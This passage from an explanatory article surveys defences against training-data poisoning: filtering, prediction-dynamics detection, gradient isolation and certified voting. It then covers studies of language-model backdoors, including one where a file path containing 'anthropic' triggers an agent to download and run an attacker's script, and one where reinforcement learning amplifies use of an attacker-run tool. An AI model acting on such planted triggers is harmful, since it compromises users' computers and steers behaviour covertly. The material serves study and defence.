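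Bridging examples are another problem, as the earlier number line shows. Class A has 100 examples at 0, class B has 100 at 10, and the target at 6.5 is truly a B. The attacker's single point at 6, correctly labelled A, is closer to the B examples, so the filter would discard it. But suppose the attacker puts the point at 4.9 instead. Its 100 nearest neighbours are now all A examples, and the filter keeps it. A maximum-margin classifier then places the boundary at

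$$\frac{4.9 + 10}{2} = 7.45$$

which is still beyond the target. Any point between 3 and 5 would both pass the filter and work.

The filter also discards useful examples such as the point at 6, which had a true label and corrected a mistake in the clean model. Something similar would probably happen with refusals, where a neighbour filter could discard legitimate examples meant to reduce over-refusal along with the crafted ones.

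*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a poisoning attack on language-model training data that survived all 11 data-level defences tried against it. Most of these tests used datasets that consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

### Watching how the model learns

Carlini's chains of blended images have no labels to compare with their neighbours', so they need a different kind of check. The simplest is to test whether small groups of images lie on a straight line in pixel space, as the blends do. Carlini found the blends this way in under ten minutes on a GPU. Grouping the data by pixel similarity also worked, because the blends ended up together in the largest cluster. But these checks depend on how the attacker made the images. A path from an image generator doesn't follow a straight line in pixel space, and small shifts in colour or position could break up the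 cluster.

A third method uses changes in the model's predictions for each image during training, rather than the image's appearance. The label spreads along the chain from one blend to the next, so the predictions for each blend should change in the same way as those for the blend before it, but a little later. Predictions for an ordinary image depend on many other images at once, so they shouldn't track those for any single image as closely.

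Let $f_i(u)$ be the model's list of class probabilities for image $u$ after epoch $i$. The change over the next epoch is

$$d_i(u) = f_{i+1}(u) - f_i(u)$$

The detector compares the changes for one image with the changes for another image an epoch later, essentially by computing

$$I(u,v) = \sum_i \big\|d_i(u) - d_{i+1}(v)\big\|^2$$

A low score means that $v$ followed $u$ closely. For example, a step adds nothing to the score if the probability of "bird" rises by 0.4 for one blend and by 0.4 for the next blend an epoch later, and the probabilities of the other classes fall by the same amounts for both blends. For each image, the detector averages the five lowest scores and flags the image if the average is unusually low.

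In one FixMatch run with 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, while every crafted image scored below 0.0002. The method separated crafted from clean images perfectly in every setting Carlini tested where the attack had worked. Where the attack had failed, the method still found all the crafted images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Removing those clean images did not measurably reduce accuracy.

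The developer has to train twice, first to find the crafted images and then again without them. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which also influence one another strongly. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the detector. An attacker might try to make each blend respond to more of the ordinary images, but those images could pull the blend back towards its true class and weaken the attack.

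For labelled data, developers can instead compare the gradients of training examples. In *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that when pixel changes must stay small, only some of the crafted images push the weights towards the attacker's label. The gradients of those images become isolated from the rest of their class. The defence groups training examples by gradient at intervals during training and drops any isolated ones. It greatly reduced the success of the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks.

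Unlike neighbour filtering, this method doesn't need a clean network, but it may still drop unusual legitimate examples. It is also less effective when crafted examples resemble one another, because a large batch of near-identical poisons would not be isolated.

Another option is differentially private training, which limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. Its protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows. According to Carlini, this makes it useful only against attackers who add fewer than about three to five examples, far below the 50 or so in a typical chain.

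### Taking a vote

The defences described so far work by detecting crafted examples or reducing their influence, and a new attack may get around them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a particular answer, whatever the crafted examples look like.

Like the learner that Blum and colleagues analysed, the best-known approach splits the data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding an example affects one part and at most one vote.

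Suppose 25 models vote on a photograph, and 17 choose "airplane" while 8 choose "frog". The attacker wants "frog" to win. Each added example can at best switch one model from "airplane" to "frog", which reduces the lead of nine votes by two. After four such switches the vote is 13 to 12 and "airplane" still wins. After five it is 12 to 13. The answer is therefore safe against any four added examples. In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer is safe against

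$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. An attacker who alters an example already in the dataset may affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so each alteration counts as two.

Splitting the training data among more models allows a bigger lead in the vote, but gives each model less to learn from. Levine and Feizi (2020) tested the method on CIFAR-10 in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. With 50 models, each trained on about 1,000 images, the vote was right on about 70% of test images, whereas a single network trained on all the data can exceed 90%. For half of the test images, the method guaranteed the correct answer against nine added examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to about 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered only five added examples, because models trained on 200 images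 each disagreed too often to produce large leads.

A guarantee against nine examples is small compared with the 500 that gradient matching typically used on the same dataset, but it is a minimum. A vote might survive many more poisons if they were not designed to defeat it. The guarantee also depends on how easy the task is. For handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples, it covered more than 500 added examples for half of the test images. This fits the lethal dose conjecture that easier inputs can withstand more poisons.

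Splitting the data needn't make training take more compute, since each model sees only its own part, but every answer requires running all the models. This defense would be difficult to use for large language models. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. Chatbots also write long replies, which are hard to count as votes.

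### Does clean training remove the change?

Later training on clean data may not undo the effect of crafted examples that get through every earlier check. In the Nightshade experiments on images, the attack still worked most of the time after further clean training. Results for language models have varied greatly.

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text and used no trigger, so it changed how the models treated ordinary questions. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and measured how often it gave a higher probability to answers favouring the chosen company. Fine-tuning reduced the increase caused by poisoning from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in the smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

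*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with a backdoor. The researchers, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that a file path containing the word "anthropic" calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

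Each model then went through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The stages used example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The table shows how often the finished models produced the attacker's command. "Any of 32" counts a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. The rare string is a sequence of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it.

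| Model size | File path, single attempt | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure can mislead, because a command with just an 8% chance of appearing in each independent attempt has about a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 32. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer, but the single-attempt rate of 50.9% better indicates how strongly the model learned the response.

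Clean training did not remove this backdoor. For the largest model, the any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% before the clean training to 92.0% after its first stage. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had already learned the association but did not yet know the conversation format in which they tested it. The two later stages left the rate almost unchanged. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

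Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents, based on a separate test in which 2,500 documents made up 0.0005%. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the data, although one with access to other sources might do better. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests when the 4-billion-parameter model had 32 attempts at each, compared with 20% at the full 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

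The two studies differ in more than whether the change had a trigger, so they don't establish that triggered changes survive clean training and untriggered ones fade, as the rarity explanation would predict. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per experiment, which they must have repeated many thousands of times to reach 0.1%, whereas Hu and colleagues wrote documents on 10,000 topics. Variety may help a model learn an association that holds in new settings instead of memorising particular sentences. The form of the documents also mattered. When Hu and colleagues replaced the plain statements with sample conversations showing the behaviour, the any-of-32 rate for file paths fell from 92.7% to 3.2% in the largest model.

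Larger models lost more of the planted preference but kept more of the backdoor. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to the largest current models is a guess.

Later training can even strengthen a planted behaviour if it earns reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to make them sometimes consult an online tool run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time. The tool always gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward than working alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other inputs. The tool's replies could also teach the model biases, such as a preference for a brand,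 that remained after the model stopped using the tool. The attack works only if the developer lets the model contact the attacker's tool during training, so blocking unknown tools would stop it.

Finding such behaviour afterwards is difficult. Zhang reports that language models told to look for it were right in only 4.5% of the cases they flagged, even after repeated improvements to their instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest checking what an agent is about to do instead of searching for the poison. A developer can run the agent in a sealed environment, restrict it to approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks can stop a command that downloads an unknown script, whatever caused the model to write it. They help much less when poisoning has changed how a model describes a company or which photographs it calls frogs, because there is no forbidden action to block.
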